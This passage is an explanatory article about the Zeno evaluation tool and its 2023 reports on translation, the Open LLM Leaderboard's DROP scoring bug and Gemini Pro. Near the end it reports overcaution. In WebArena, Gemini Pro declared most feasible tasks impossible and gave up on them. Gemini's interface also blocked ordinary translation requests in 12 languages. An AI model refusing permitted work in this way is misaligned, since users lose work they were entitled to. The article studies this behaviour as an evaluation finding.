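# Ángel Alexander Cabrera, Zeno and its public comparisons of large language models

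## What Zeno is and how it was extended to language models

Zeno is an open-source tool for finding out where a machine learning model fails. Ángel Alexander Cabrera built it with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University during his doctorate there in human-centered AI, in which he used interface design and data visualization to help people understand and improve AI systems. MLOps Community's *Authoring Interactive, Shareable AI Evaluation Reports with Zeno* (2023), the page for a talk he gave, lists him as a co-founder of Zeno. In 2023 the team extended the tool to large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Cabrera, his Carnegie Mellon colleague Graham Neubig and others then used it to publish comparisons of these models, first covering translation and a public leaderboard, and later Google's Gemini Pro. Newer models have long since overtaken the ones they compared.

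The usual way to evaluate a model is to run it on a set of test examples and compute one number, such as accuracy, the share of examples it gets right. Because that number is an average, it can be good even when the model fails badly on some groups of examples. In *Zeno*, Cabrera, Fu and colleagues (2023) cite Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's well-known finding that facial classification models did significantly worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Finding such a gap requires computing the score separately for each group. A slice is a subset of test examples that share a property, and behavioral evaluation is testing a model on particular kinds of input instead of relying on the overall score.

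Before designing the tool, Cabrera and colleagues interviewed 18 people who develop or deploy machine learning models. All 18 worked to raise overall scores and also looked at how their models handled real uses. An engineer at a chatbot company said that a model can do very well on its training data, but "when you go to ship the product, it doesn't work nearly as well." Ten of the 18 kept special test sets for behaviors they cared about. None of those who did this kind of testing used a standard framework, mostly because existing tools did not fit their data or models. Fourteen had trouble explaining a model's performance to managers and other colleagues. One company that made speech-training software had to switch from Google's transcription service to Amazon's after an update stopped Google's from detecting filler words such as "um". The product depended on those words, though losing them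 might hardly have changed a general transcription score.

### The parts of the tool

Zeno had a programming side and a visual side. On the programming side, the user wrote four kinds of short Python functions. A "model" function ran a model and returned its outputs, and a "metric" function turned a set of outputs into a number. Zeno required both of these, but the other two kinds were optional. A "distill" function computed a new property of each example, such as the loudness of a recording, because datasets often lack the property a user wants to sort by. A "transform" function made altered copies of the examples, such as recordings with added noise, so that the user could see whether the model still performed well.

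The visual interface required no programming. One page displayed the examples with the model's outputs, next to a small chart for each property. If the user dragged across the loudness chart to select quiet recordings, the examples, the other charts and the score changed to match. The user could save that selection as a slice, which Zeno listed with its size and score. A second page showed the saved slices in a table with one column per model, and an arrow marked any slice whose score had fallen significantly from one model version to the next.

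Users could also attach an expectation to a slice, for example accuracy above 70%, and Zeno marked in red each model that missed it. Cabrera and colleagues called these expectations behavioral unit tests, after the small automatic checks that programmers write for their code. In their paper, a "report" was a collection of slices with such tests that users could export as a PDF. The public web pages that made Zeno better known later in the year were also called reports, but those combined running text with interactive charts.

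### Four practitioners try it

Cabrera and colleagues tested Zeno with four people, each of whom brought a model or system they were developing or auditing. Each study took an hour and included an interview about how the person normally worked.

In the most telling of the four, a researcher was auditing a breast cancer model on 6,635 images. The researcher had only ever looked at overall scores. The model was about 80% accurate, but its errors were hard to explain because the dataset had almost no descriptive information. On the advice of medical imaging specialists, the researcher wrote dozens of distill functions to compute physical properties of the images, then filtered on them. The model was significantly worse on images with denser tissue, which human radiologists also find harder. The researcher also found that many of the image patches contained only background, which had affected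 the overall score.

A second participant was developing a model that worked out which way a speaker was facing, and had 11,520 recordings to test it on. The participant already knew that the model did well at one, two and three meters and poorly at five, confirmed this at a glance in Zeno, and saw from pictures of the sound that the weaker signal might be the cause. A third, whose model sorted smartphone screenshots by type, browsed some of the 10,000 test images and noticed new failures within seconds, then confirmed a suspicion that the model did worse on the rarer types. The fourth had no technical background and studied bias in AI systems. This participant searched two million images generated by Stable Diffusion and found that every image whose prompt contained "scientist" showed a man.

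The case studies were an easy test of Zeno. The researchers helped set it up, all four participants were working with early-stage models, and no comparison group worked on the same problems with other software. Some of the findings matched what the participants already believed. The breast cancer case is stronger evidence than the others because the participant found failures that ordinary scripts had missed. Cabrera and colleagues concede that they did not thoroughly explore long-term use, one of the purposes they designed Zeno for.

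### From the first tool to Zeno Hub

None of the four brought a language model that answers questions or writes text. The team's first step toward such models was a small add-on for Evals, OpenAI's library of tests for large language models. Evals saves a file of results after each run, and the add-on opened that file in Zeno's visual interface. The demonstration used multiple-choice questions about medicine. The team then set up a public hub for these results, where contributors could add a test with a description and, optionally, a second results file on the same dataset so that visitors could compare two models. The team archived the hub's code on 10 October 2023.

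Zeno Build came next, and Neubig became involved. Ecosyste.ms' *zeno-build* (2023), an entry in an index of open-source software, dates the start of the project to 17 April 2023. It began as a library for developers to build an application on a language model, run it under many settings and compare the results. Zeno's package page for the library already advertised two finished comparisons, one of chatbots and one of translation systems, the second by Neubig and Zhiwei He.

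The next step was Zeno Hub, a public website where people could upload model outputs, explore them and write about them, and where the later reports appeared. The CHI paper had mentioned a plan for a different "ZenoHub", where people would share their functions. The software for uploading data was first released on 30 August 2023, according to piwheels' *zeno-client* (2023), so the Hub probably dates from about then. On 5 October the team archived the original tool and directed its users to the Hub. Zeno Build shrank to a collection of worked examples for the new site.

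The first Zeno ran the model itself by calling a function the user supplied. With the Hub, users ran their models wherever they liked and uploaded the outputs. This suited language models well, since many are available only through a company's paid service and others need expensive hardware. It also meant that visitors could read every output on the site but had to trust the uploader's account of how the model had produced it.

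### How a comparison reached the Hub

The worked examples in Zeno Build are notebooks, documents that mix explanation with code the reader can run. One of them compares two open models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

1. The user creates a project on the Hub, gives it a name and chooses a view, which determines how each example will look on the screen. The GSM8K notebook uses a ready-made view for short texts. Another notebook, on tax questions, asks for formatted text instead.
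2. The user uploads the dataset as a table with one row per problem: an identifier, the question and the correct answer. Any further column becomes a property for filtering. A notebook on reading comprehension adds the length of the passage, the length of the question and the type of answer.
3. For each model, the user uploads a second table with the same identifiers and the model's outputs. The GSM8K table also holds the length of each output and a score for whether it was right. In this case nobody had to run a model at all, because the notebook fetches outputs that the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, had already stored.
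4. The user defines the metrics. In the notebooks each metric is simply the mean of a column, so that accuracy is the mean of the column of scores. (The code does this while creating the project, before the column exists.)
5. The user makes slices on the website. The user guide from Zeno (2023) gives the example of customer-service replies of at most 100 characters that contain the word "sorry". One types the word into a box, drags a slider for the length and saves the result.
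6. The user builds charts by picking slices, metrics and models. A separate page puts two models' outputs side by side and can sort them by the difference in score, which brings the examples where one model did far better to the top.
7. The user writes a report around the charts and publishes it. Charts in a Zeno report stay linked to the data, so a reader who doubts a bar can look at the examples behind it.

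In step four, the Hub averaged scores that the user had already worked out. The user's own code determined which answers counted as right. The tax notebook, for instance, marks an answer as correct if a simplified version of it exactly matches the number of the right option. If the simplification went wrong, the Hub would include the incorrect scores in its average, though a reader who opened the examples might notice the mistakes.

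### What a slice can reveal

To see why this is worth doing, suppose two models answer the same 200 questions, of which 160 are short and 40 are long.

| | Short questions (160) | Long questions (40) | All questions (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 128 right (80%) | 32 right (80%) | 160 right (80%) |
| Model B | 144 right (90%) | 16 right (40%) | 160 right (80%) |

The two models would tie on a leaderboard. Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracy on each slice, weighted by that slice's share of the questions. For model B that is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 72% + 8% = 80%. Whoever builds the test sets these weights. If half the questions were long, model A would still score 80%, but model B would drop to 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%. Model A is therefore the better choice for someone with long questions, even though model B is better on short ones.

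In the fall of 2023, Cabrera argued to two audiences that a single overall score is not enough to evaluate a model. The first audience was at a meeting held on 24 October by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. In his slides for the meeting, *Generative AI Evaluation Platform*, Cabrera (2023) argued that benchmarks, human ratings and scoring by other AI models all produce a table of overall scores. His examples included the Open LLM Leaderboard and Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. He also gave the hypothetical example of a model that summarizes text with 76% accuracy. Nobody can tell from that figure whether the summaries are grammatical, stay good for very long texts, are faithful to the source or leak sensitive information. In Mozilla Foundation's *This is a profile of Zeno, a Mozilla Technology Fund awardee*, he said more bluntly that "calculating one number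 for accuracy and calling it a day" does not work.

His remedy was the interactive report, which stays tied to the underlying data and which an author can repeat on new models and datasets. In the talk posted on 1 November for MLOps Community, a group for people who run machine learning systems, he said he hoped developers and outside auditors would share their evaluations this way. The complaint about single numbers seems right, and the invented example supports it. The remedy is harder to judge. A leaderboard treats every model alike, which leaves little room to choose a flattering number, but a report's author picks the slices, and that freedom creates a statistical problem.

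### Chance findings

A person who searches through many slices will find some differences by luck. If two models are equally good and a test wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time, the probability of at least one false alarm over 20 independent slices is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. Over 100 slices, the expected number of false alarms is about five. In practice slices overlap, which changes the 64%, but the expected share of slices with false alarms stays at 5%.

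A gap between two models is also more likely to be luck when the slice is small. In the invented example, the gap on long questions is 40 percentage points. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, is √(0.8 × 0.2/40 + 0.4 × 0.6/40) = 0.10, or 10 points. A gap of four standard errors is very unlikely to be luck, even for someone who tried 20 slices before finding it. If a slice had only ten questions, and one model got eight right and the other five, the gap would be 30 points with a standard error of about 20. That gap would look large on a bar chart, but a user who checks many slices will find several like it by chance.

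Zeno helps users judge small slices but does much less about the risk that trying many slices will turn up failures by chance. It shows each slice's size next to its score, and users can open the examples to judge whether they have anything in common besides failure. The closest thing to a real safeguard is the behavioral unit test in the original tool, because a user who writes down an expectation and later checks it on a new model is no longer searching. But Cabrera and colleagues describe no correction for the number of slices a user has tried, and some features increase the risk. Sorting examples by the difference between two models brings the extreme cases to the top, including those that are due to chance. Automated search can also try far more groups than a person would, and Cabrera told the Mozilla Foundation that the team had added a tool to find groups of examples with very high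 error automatically.

Analysts have to apply the standard remedies outside the tool. They can require stronger evidence as the number of slices grows, for instance by dividing the 5% significance threshold by that number, or they can search half of the examples and check any findings on the other half. Publishing the data also helps, because a skeptical reader can rerun the comparison, but the reader still cannot tell how many filters the author tried and dropped before choosing which charts to show.

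## The 2023 reports on translation and on the Open LLM Leaderboard

In mid-2023 Neubig and Zhiwei He published the Zeno GPT-MT Report, which examined whether OpenAI's general-purpose GPT language models could replace dedicated translation systems such as Google Translate. Dedicated systems had traditionally learned from sentences paired with their translations, while the GPT models had learned from general text and translated when prompted.

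Zeno's configuration file for the analysis lists 18 translation directions among ten languages: eight into English, eight out of it, and two between French and German. Two of the ten, Icelandic and Hausa, are low-resource languages, which have little text available for training models. The analysis compared three GPT models with Google's and Microsoft's translation services and the best systems from WMT, a yearly conference with a translation contest. The GPT models were text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo (then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT) and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 got only a zero-shot prompt, which asks for a translation without showing any solved examples.

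GPT-4 appears twice in the list, with the same stored outputs. The second entry adds a step that, judging by its name in the code, removes a language name from the start of the output. A person would ignore a stray "German:" before a good translation, but it counts as an error under an automatic metric, so evaluators have to decide whether to remove it before scoring.

The file's scoring metrics include chrF, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures the overlap of characters and words with a reference translation, and COMET, a trained model that estimates translation quality. They also include the ratio of the output's length to the reference's. The file lists properties for slicing the data, such as sentence length, the amount of preceding context and the share of capital letters.

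The team probably did not generate all the translations itself. Zeno's *translation-report*, the public Hugging Face page for the analysis, has a folder called "gpt-MT". Awadalla's *How Good Are GPT Models at Machine Translation?*, a Microsoft study from the same year, also covers 18 translation directions. The Hugging Face page later stopped working and displayed a runtime error.

### What Neubig found

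Neubig discussed the results in an interview with Slator, which covers the language industry. GPT-4 was very competitive with the dedicated systems, and often better, when translating into English. It was often a bit worse when translating out of English, though it remained competitive for languages with plenty of training text. (Slator's written introduction to the interview reverses these directions.) Neubig called the results for translation into low-resource languages "dismal". GPT-4 was competitive when translating out of those languages, but still behind the commercial services. It was also much better than the other GPT models, so these favorable results don't apply to the free ChatGPT of the time.

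The GPT models were relatively good at non-literal translation and at anything that depended on earlier sentences, such as choosing the right pronoun. Google Translate seemed to ignore earlier sentences. Neubig's team got identical translations from it whether they sent a whole document or the same sentences one by one. DeepL, another commercial service, did use context and gained a lot from it, but Neubig had not looked at it closely because it did not support all the languages.

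The GPT models sometimes left out small pieces of content in long sentences, while the dedicated systems stayed reasonably faithful. Neubig thought this dangerous even when a human corrects the translation afterwards, because the remaining text reads so naturally that the editor may not notice the omission.

The GPT models also occasionally produced strange output. In roughly one of every thousand translations from English to Japanese, the Japanese sentence was followed by the same sentence in Latin letters. Neubig's explanation was that the model had learned from language textbooks on the internet, which often print English, Japanese and romanized Japanese together.

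If one translation in a thousand scored 0 instead of 60, the average would fall by only 0.06 points, but the fault would still matter a great deal to someone who publishes translations without checking them. Neubig suggested telling the model to output only the translation, and prompting it again whenever an output was much shorter or longer than its source. He also mentioned quality estimation, in which another model evaluates a translation without a reference.

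These findings are useful, but they come from one analyst filtering the data until something interesting turned up, and Neubig gave the interviewer few numbers. The missing content and the romanized Japanese are the most convincing findings because anyone who reads the outputs can see them. The claim about non-literal translation depends more on the metrics.

### What the translations cost

According to the GPT-MT Report, GPT-3.5 Turbo cost about one-twelfth as much as Google Translate and one twenty-fifth as much as DeepL, which amazed Slator's interviewer. Neubig added that GPT-4 cost about four times as much as Google Translate when the prompt contained no examples (zero-shot). With five solved examples in the prompt (five-shot), GPT-3.5 Turbo cost about the same as Google Translate, and GPT-4 cost about 20 times as much.

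The examples matter so much because of how the companies charge. Google charged for each character of the source text and nothing for the output. OpenAI charged for tokens, the short pieces into which a model breaks text, and counted both directions:

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

A five-shot prompt contains five source sentences and their translations plus the sentence the user wants translated, and the user pays for all eleven every time.

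*ChatGPT MT* (Robinson, Ogayo and colleagues, 2023), a larger study that Neubig co-wrote, gives its own estimates of the cost of translating 1,012 English sentences. The estimate for Google was $2.66 per language. The table shows the study's estimates as multiples of that price.

| System | Neubig's account (Google = 1) | Robinson and colleagues (Google = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, zero-shot | about 0.08 | 0.13 |
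| GPT-3.5 Turbo, five-shot | about 1 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | about 4 | not estimated |
| GPT-4, five-shot | about 20 | 9.7 |
| NLLB, an open translation model | not given | 0.03 |

The two accounts give the same order but differ by a factor of about two for the five-shot prompts. Some difference is expected because the ratio depends on the languages and the length of the prompts. OpenAI's software splits each character of some scripts into several tokens, which makes those languages expensive. The GPT-4 figure is also an average over 20 languages, while the GPT-3.5 Turbo figures cover 203.

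Robinson and colleagues found that including five examples in the prompt raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's chrF by only 0.88 points on average, for nearly four times the price. Neubig concluded that the GPT models were probably still the more expensive choice, because the cheap one was not quite good enough, which left the expensive one.

### From ten languages to 204

The GPT-MT Report covered only two low-resource languages, too few to show much about the rest. Robinson and colleagues used FLORES-200, a set of sentences from English Wikipedia that translators had put into 203 other language varieties. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they call ChatGPT, on all 203. They compared it with Google Translate on the 115 that Google supported, and with NLLB ("No Language Left Behind"), Meta's open translation model, on 201.

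They tested only translation out of English. OpenAI had probably trained its models on Wikipedia, so the correct answers for translation into English might have been in the training data. The same problem could affect the GPT-MT Report's good results for translation into English if the English side of its test sentences was online before OpenAI trained GPT-4.

ChatGPT did worse than NLLB on 169 of the 201 languages, or 84.1%. In their abstract, Robinson and colleagues attribute this figure to "GPT models" in general, but the figure is for GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. With five examples, ChatGPT beat NLLB on 47% of the high-resource languages and 6% of the low-resource ones. The best predictor of how ChatGPT compared with NLLB was the number of Wikipedia pages in the language, and ChatGPT did especially badly on African languages. Google beat every other system on 100 of its 115 languages.

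ChatGPT did poorly partly because it often answered in the wrong language. According to an automatic language identifier, its zero-shot output was in the requested language only 72% of the time, compared with 90% for five-shot GPT-4 and 91% for NLLB. The identifier may have confused some closely related languages.

ChatGPT's worst result relative to NLLB was for Serbian in the Cyrillic alphabet, where it scored 3.3 and NLLB scored 59.7. Serbian is also written in a Latin alphabet, and even a perfect translation in that alphabet would share almost no characters with the Cyrillic reference. It seems more likely that ChatGPT used the Latin alphabet than that it was unable to translate into Serbian, and reading a few outputs would show which is true.

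GPT-4 was too expensive to run on everything, so Robinson and colleagues tested it on only 20 languages. They sorted the full list by the gap between ChatGPT and NLLB and took roughly every tenth language. The sample seems representative because ChatGPT trailed NLLB on 16 of the 20 languages, or 80%, close to the 84.1% on which it trailed overall. GPT-4 trailed NLLB on 14, tied on one and led on five.

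Their summary of average scores is easy to misread because the averages cover different sets of languages. GPT-4's average chrF of 44.6 covers 20 languages, while NLLB's 45.3 covers 201. On the 20 languages they share, NLLB averages 49.9, more than five points above GPT-4.

| Language | GPT-4 | NLLB | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 27.7 | 41.4 | 43.5 |
| Hausa | 40.3 | 53.5 | 53.2 |
| Irish | 53.0 | 58.0 | 60.1 |
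| Ukrainian | 56.3 | 56.3 | 58.6 |
| French | 71.7 | 69.7 | 72.7 |
| Tok Pisin | 49.5 | 41.6 | not supported |
| Average of all 20 | 44.6 | 49.9 | 11 languages only |

Cabrera helped to put these results on Zeno Hub, and in the accompanying "GPT MT Benchmark Report" he compared language models with dedicated systems, particularly for low-resource languages. Zeno's front page lists his project "GPT MT Benchmark" with 20.2k examples. That matches 20 languages times 1,012 sentences (20,240), so the project probably holds only the languages on which GPT-4 ran. If so, visitors could read the translations for about a tenth of the languages in the study, a tenth that does not include the puzzling Serbian case.

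### Neubig's two forecasts

Neubig had not tested NLLB for the GPT-MT Report, but he guessed in the interview that on low-resource languages it would be "similar to or worse than the GPT-4 models." His later paper with Robinson and colleagues contradicts this guess for translation out of English. NLLB beat GPT-4 by 13 points on Hausa, one of the two low-resource languages in the GPT-MT Report, and by 14 on Igbo, although GPT-4 won on Tok Pisin and one variety of Arabic. Neubig may have been thinking of translation into English, which they did not test.

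The guess was reasonable at the time, because GPT-4 was newer, more famous and, by Neubig's account, certainly larger than the system behind Google Translate. But a model can't translate well into a language that barely appears in its training data, and Neubig said in the interview that engineers of multilingual translation systems look for every source of data they can find.

He also expected serious companies to take a general-purpose language model and fine-tune it (train it further) on translation. One attraction was control, since a customer can ask a language model for a formal translation, whereas developers previously had to train a separate model for it. If companies did this, he said, one could say that the language models had won, although specialized translation models would still exist.

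The 2023 scores cannot be used to test this forecast, because they compare finished systems and give little evidence about which starting point is best. NLLB did better than the general models on most of the low-resource languages at a small fraction of the cost, so such a company would need fine-tuning to supply a good deal of knowledge of those languages that the general models lacked.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

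The translation reports compared a handful of systems that the analysts had chosen. The Open LLM Leaderboard was much larger. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, started it because its staff could not reproduce the scores that model developers published. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* recounts that developers often gave no code and used whatever setup made their model look best. The leaderboard gave every model the same questions in the same order. Hugging Face evaluated more than 11,000 models before archiving it.

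Until the fall of 2023, the Open LLM Leaderboard ranked models by their average score on four multiple-choice tests. MMLU tests knowledge in many fields, and ARC tests school science. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible next step in a series of actions, and TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common falsehoods. The Zeno team loaded stored answers to all four tests into the Hub and published a report, "What does the OpenLLM Leaderboard measure?", under the account name a13x. The report's one-line description on the Hub includes the advice to "double-check before using the top-ranked model."

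One reason for that advice is that the tests differ greatly in size. The Hub lists about 14,000 questions for MMLU and 817 for TruthfulQA. If each test counts for a quarter of the average, a single TruthfulQA question counts about 17 times as much as an MMLU question. A developer can therefore climb the ranking by improving on a few hundred questions that may be irrelevant to a user's needs.

Hugging Face then added three tests. clefourrier (2023), a member of its staff, conceded in the announcement, *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update*, that the original four measured mostly knowledge and some reasoning. The new tests were GSM8K, which consists of math word problems; WinoGrande, in which a model picks one of two words to complete a sentence; and DROP, which asks questions about a paragraph that require counting, sorting or arithmetic. Hugging Face re-ran more than 2,000 models. The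 order of the basic pretrained models hardly changed, but many of the larger fine-tuned ones changed rank. Cabrera's account published a second Hub report, "What's in the Updated OpenLLM Leaderboard?", about the new tests.

In DROP the model writes its own answer, and the scoring software made errors both in finding where the answer ended and in checking whether it matched the correct one. A multiple-choice test doesn't need these steps, because the software only has to check which option the model gives the highest probability.

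### What was wrong with DROP

Three weeks after the update, Hugging Face explained the problem in a post subtitled "DROP deep dive". Cabrera's Hugging Face profile lists the post as his article, confirming that he contributed, though the post credits the findings to the Zeno team as a whole.

The first clue was that most models had an overall F1 score below 10 out of 100 on DROP, including models that did well on everything else, according to Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*. F1 combines the share of the model's answer that appears in the correct answer with the share of the correct answer that appears in the model's.

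Hugging Face's staff found the first fault themselves. In one case the correct answer was 10, and the model wrote 10, followed by two line breaks and the start of a new passage about a census. The scoring code split text at spaces but not at line breaks, so it treated "10" and the next word as one item. When the code then converted numbers to a standard form, the correct answer became "10.0", but the model's 10 stayed the same because it was still attached to a word. A later step separated the two, but "10" did not match "10.0", so the model's correct answer scored zero.

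This did not seem enough to explain such low scores, so the Zeno team examined the stored outputs of five models. Falcon-180B and Mistral-7B had scored suspiciously low, Yi-34B and Tigerbot-70B had scored well, and XGLM-7.5B was in between. The team found two patterns:

- No model had got a single answer with a decimal point right.
- Good models that wrote long answers had lower scores.

The investigators traced both patterns to one setting, which cut off the model's output at the first period. This shortened an answer of 12.25 to 12. The long answers came from the few-shot prompt, which showed each model some solved examples before the real question. The better models copied that format, so after answering they began to invent the next passage and continued until they reached a period.

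The extra words would have greatly lowered the score even without the number fault. In the census example, the model's answer came to seven distinct items after processing, one of which was the correct 10. If the two tens had matched, one seventh of the model's answer would have been right and all of the correct answer would have been present. The model's correct answer would then have received an ordinary F1 of 2 × (1/7 × 1)/(1/7 + 1) = 0.25, or 25 points out of 100.

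To test the explanation, Hugging Face cut the stored answers at the first line break instead and recomputed the scores. The DROP scores then agreed well with those from the other tests, as the explanation predicted. This agreement alone would be weak evidence, because a test of a new ability need not agree with older tests, but the examples had already shown correct answers marked wrong. The change was only a partial fix, since nobody could restore the digits that the software had cut off.

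A full repair meant running the models again. In 10% of cases the correct answer was a decimal and the model had been cut off after a correct beginning. Counting other answers that might have lost digits, and those spoiled by the number fault, Hugging Face estimated that it would have to repeat more than half of the examples. The whole update had already taken eight years of computing time on graphics processors, according to the post, much of it for DROP. (The original announcement had said one year.)

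The scoring code came from a widely used collection of tests maintained by EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and followed DROP's official code very closely. Correcting it therefore required a new version of the benchmark's scoring, and Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard until someone wrote one.

In the discussion below clefourrier's announcement, a user called binhtang reported the period problem without using Zeno, after reading the code and noticing that Mistral-7B had answered 10 correctly and then started a passage about a basketball team. On 30 November clefourrier replied that the staff had been investigating for weeks and that this was not the only problem. The Zeno team's contribution was to show that the failures were concentrated in decimals and long answers, which pointed to the cause. Both discoveries were possible only because Hugging Face had published every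 model's answers along with the scores.

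## The December 2023 comparison of Gemini Pro with GPT models

Google announced Gemini, a family of models in three sizes, on 6 December 2023. In its launch report, *Gemini*, Google said that the middle size, Gemini Pro, "outperforms inference-optimized models such as GPT-3.5", meaning models built to be cheap to run. Outsiders could not check this claim the way the Zeno team had checked DROP, because Google had released neither the models' outputs nor the full details of its tests. Google promised in a footnote to provide more details before Gemini Ultra, the largest model, became generally available.

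Readers had reason to want an independent comparison, because Google's own table compared scores obtained by different methods. On MMLU, it lists 79.1% for Gemini Pro and 70% for GPT-3.5. But Gemini Pro reasoned through each question eight times and gave the consensus answer if there was one, while GPT-3.5 used a five-shot prompt. With a five-shot prompt, Gemini Pro scored 71.8%, which cuts its lead from nine points to about two. On GSM8K, Gemini Pro's 86.5% came from a majority vote over 32 attempts, while GPT-3.5's 57.1% came from a five-shot prompt.

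A week after the announcement, Google opened Gemini Pro to developers through a programming interface, free within limits, as Banks and Gokturk announced in *It’s time for developers and enterprises to build with Gemini Pro* (2023). Five days later, on 18 December, Neubig, Cabrera and their colleagues published a comparison with OpenAI's models. The paper has the same title as the repository for its data and code, *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), from Neubig's research group, neulab. On 24 December the team posted a revised version of the paper, with scores that replace the original ones.

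Neubig proposed the project. The four lead authors, Syeda Nahida Akter, Zichun Yu, Aashiq Muhamed and Tianyue Ou, ran the experiments. Cabrera and Alex Bäuerle, who also worked on Zeno, supplied the visualization and the fine-grained analysis. The repository also credits BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM, a library that lets the same code call models from different companies.

### Four models and ten datasets

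The team tested Gemini Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. Every model got the same prompts, which removed the mismatch in Google's table, although a shared prompt can still suit one model better than another. Each task had its own Zeno report, and the repository stored the outputs by dataset and model.

The table gives the percentage each model got right on the nine English datasets. MMLU appears twice because the team also ran it with chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The tenth dataset, FLORES, tests translation, so it is covered separately.

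| Dataset | Task | Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five-shot | knowledge | 65.22 | 67.75 | 80.48 | 68.81 |
| MMLU, chain of thought | knowledge | 62.09 | 70.07 | 78.95 | 59.57 |
| BIG-Bench-Hard | reasoning | 67.53 | 71.02 | 83.90 | 60.76 |
| GSM8K | math | 76.42 | 78.01 | 92.72 | 71.65 |
| SVAMP | math | 81.10 | 82.30 | 92.60 | 81.60 |
| ASDIV | math | 85.31 | 89.07 | 92.75 | 83.16 |
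| MAWPS | math | 96.50 | 98.00 | 98.67 | 96.00 |
| HumanEval | Python code | 59.76 | 74.39 | 76.83 | 45.12 |
| ODEX | Python code | 39.86 | 52.62 | 45.79 | 40.55 |
| WebArena | using websites | 7.12 | 8.87 | 14.90 | 1.39 |

Gemini Pro trailed GPT-3.5 Turbo in every row. The repository's description of Gemini Pro's accuracy on English tasks, "comparable but slightly inferior", is fair for most of the math but not for the code, where the gaps are about 15 and 13 points. On ODEX, GPT-3.5 Turbo also beat the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo by seven points, which is a good reason to read the outputs before judging the models' ability.

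These results contradict Google's ranking, and much of the difference comes from higher scores for GPT-3.5. Google's table gives it 57.1% on GSM8K and 48.1% on HumanEval, but it scored 78.0% and 74.4% in the independent test. Google's two figures probably describe an older version of the model, because they lack the mark that Google gave to scores it had collected itself in November 2023. Gemini Pro also scored lower than Google had reported. Its five-shot MMLU score was 71.8% according to Google and 65.2% according to Neubig's team, which an older version of GPT-3.5 cannot explain. The prompts, the version of Gemini Pro that Google served to developers, or the rules for reading the answers may have differed.

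### How the scoring rules affect the result

With the five-shot prompt, the team took the first character of the output as the model's answer to an MMLU question. If the correct answer is B, a reply of "The answer is B" counts as wrong because its first character is T. The five examples in the prompt show the model the expected format, so most replies should comply, but the score still partly measures whether the model follows the format.

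With chain-of-thought prompting, the answer comes at the end of a longer text, and the software has to find it. When it found none, the team's code assumed the answer was "C". If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, that guess is right about a quarter of the time. Suppose a model would be right 80% of the time, but the software cannot find an answer in 8% of its replies. The model's score would fall by an expected 8 × (0.80 − 0.25) = 4.4 points, more than the 2.5-point gap between Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 Turbo on five-shot MMLU.

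The choice of prompt matters at least as much. Mixtral scored higher than both Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU with five-shot prompts, but lowest of the four models with chain-of-thought prompts. Its score fell by nine points on the same questions, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose by two. It is unclear from the total scores how much of Mixtral's fall came from worse reasoning and how much from answers that the software failed to find.

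### What slicing showed

The account that had published the first leaderboard report also published "Gemini MMLU" and "Gemini BBH" (for BIG-Bench-Hard) on Zeno Hub. When the analysts grouped the MMLU answers by letter, they found that Gemini Pro chose "D", the last option, too often. An accuracy score cannot show this bias, since a model that chooses D too often gains on the questions where D is right and loses on the others. The bias suggests that some of Gemini Pro's errors came from the multiple-choice format rather than missing knowledge. Shuffling the options and asking again would test this.

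On the reasoning tasks, Gemini Pro lost accuracy as the questions got longer, while the GPT models, especially GPT-4 Turbo, were less affected. The repository nevertheless lists "longer and more complex reasoning chains" among Gemini Pro's strengths. The two findings are compatible because a short question can require a long solution. But if the analyst measures solution length by each model's own output, a slice of long solutions contains different questions for different models, so their results are not directly comparable.

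The analysts sliced the math problems by number of digits and found that Gemini Pro's accuracy fell more than GPT-3.5 Turbo's as the numbers got longer. This pattern is plausible because arithmetic with long numbers is harder for a language model, but those problems may also be harder in other ways, and slicing cannot separate the causes. Changing only the numbers in a fixed set of problems could settle the question. The original Zeno's "transform" functions produced altered copies of this kind.

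The most striking slice came from *WebArena* (2023), a set of 812 tasks on working copies of websites, such as finding an order in a shop or posting on a forum. Some tasks are deliberately impossible. One asks for a shop's telephone number, which the site does not give. The correct response is to say that the task cannot be done, so the standard instructions tell the model to stop if it believes a task is impossible.

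With that hint, Gemini Pro labeled 80.6% of the 812 tasks unachievable, and GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled 47.7% unachievable. Only 36 tasks, or 4.4%, actually were. Even if the roughly 654 tasks Gemini Pro labeled unachievable included all 36, it was wrong about at least 618 of the 776 achievable tasks, or 80%. The same calculation for GPT-3.5 Turbo gives at least 45%.

A program that declared every task impossible without attempting any would score 4.4%, more than half of Gemini Pro's 7.12%. This is why *WebArena* also reports success on the feasible tasks alone. Its experiments, from earlier in 2023, found that the hint made GPT-4 give up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. Removing the hint raised GPT-4's overall success from 11.7% to 14.4% but lowered the share of impossible tasks it recognized from 78% to 44%. Gemini Pro's low score therefore partly reflects its reaction to one sentence in the instructions,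 which makes the score a weaker measure of whether it could operate a website.

### Translation and the blocked languages

For translation, the team used the same 20 languages as Robinson and colleagues, again translating from English, and measured quality with chrF. Gemini Pro averaged only 21.68 across all 20 languages because Gemini blocked most of the requests in 12 of them, meaning its programming interface returned an error instead of an answer. Its average over the other eight was 53.31.

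The two averages together show what the 12 languages contributed:

1. The scores for all 20 languages add up to 20 × 21.68 = 433.6.
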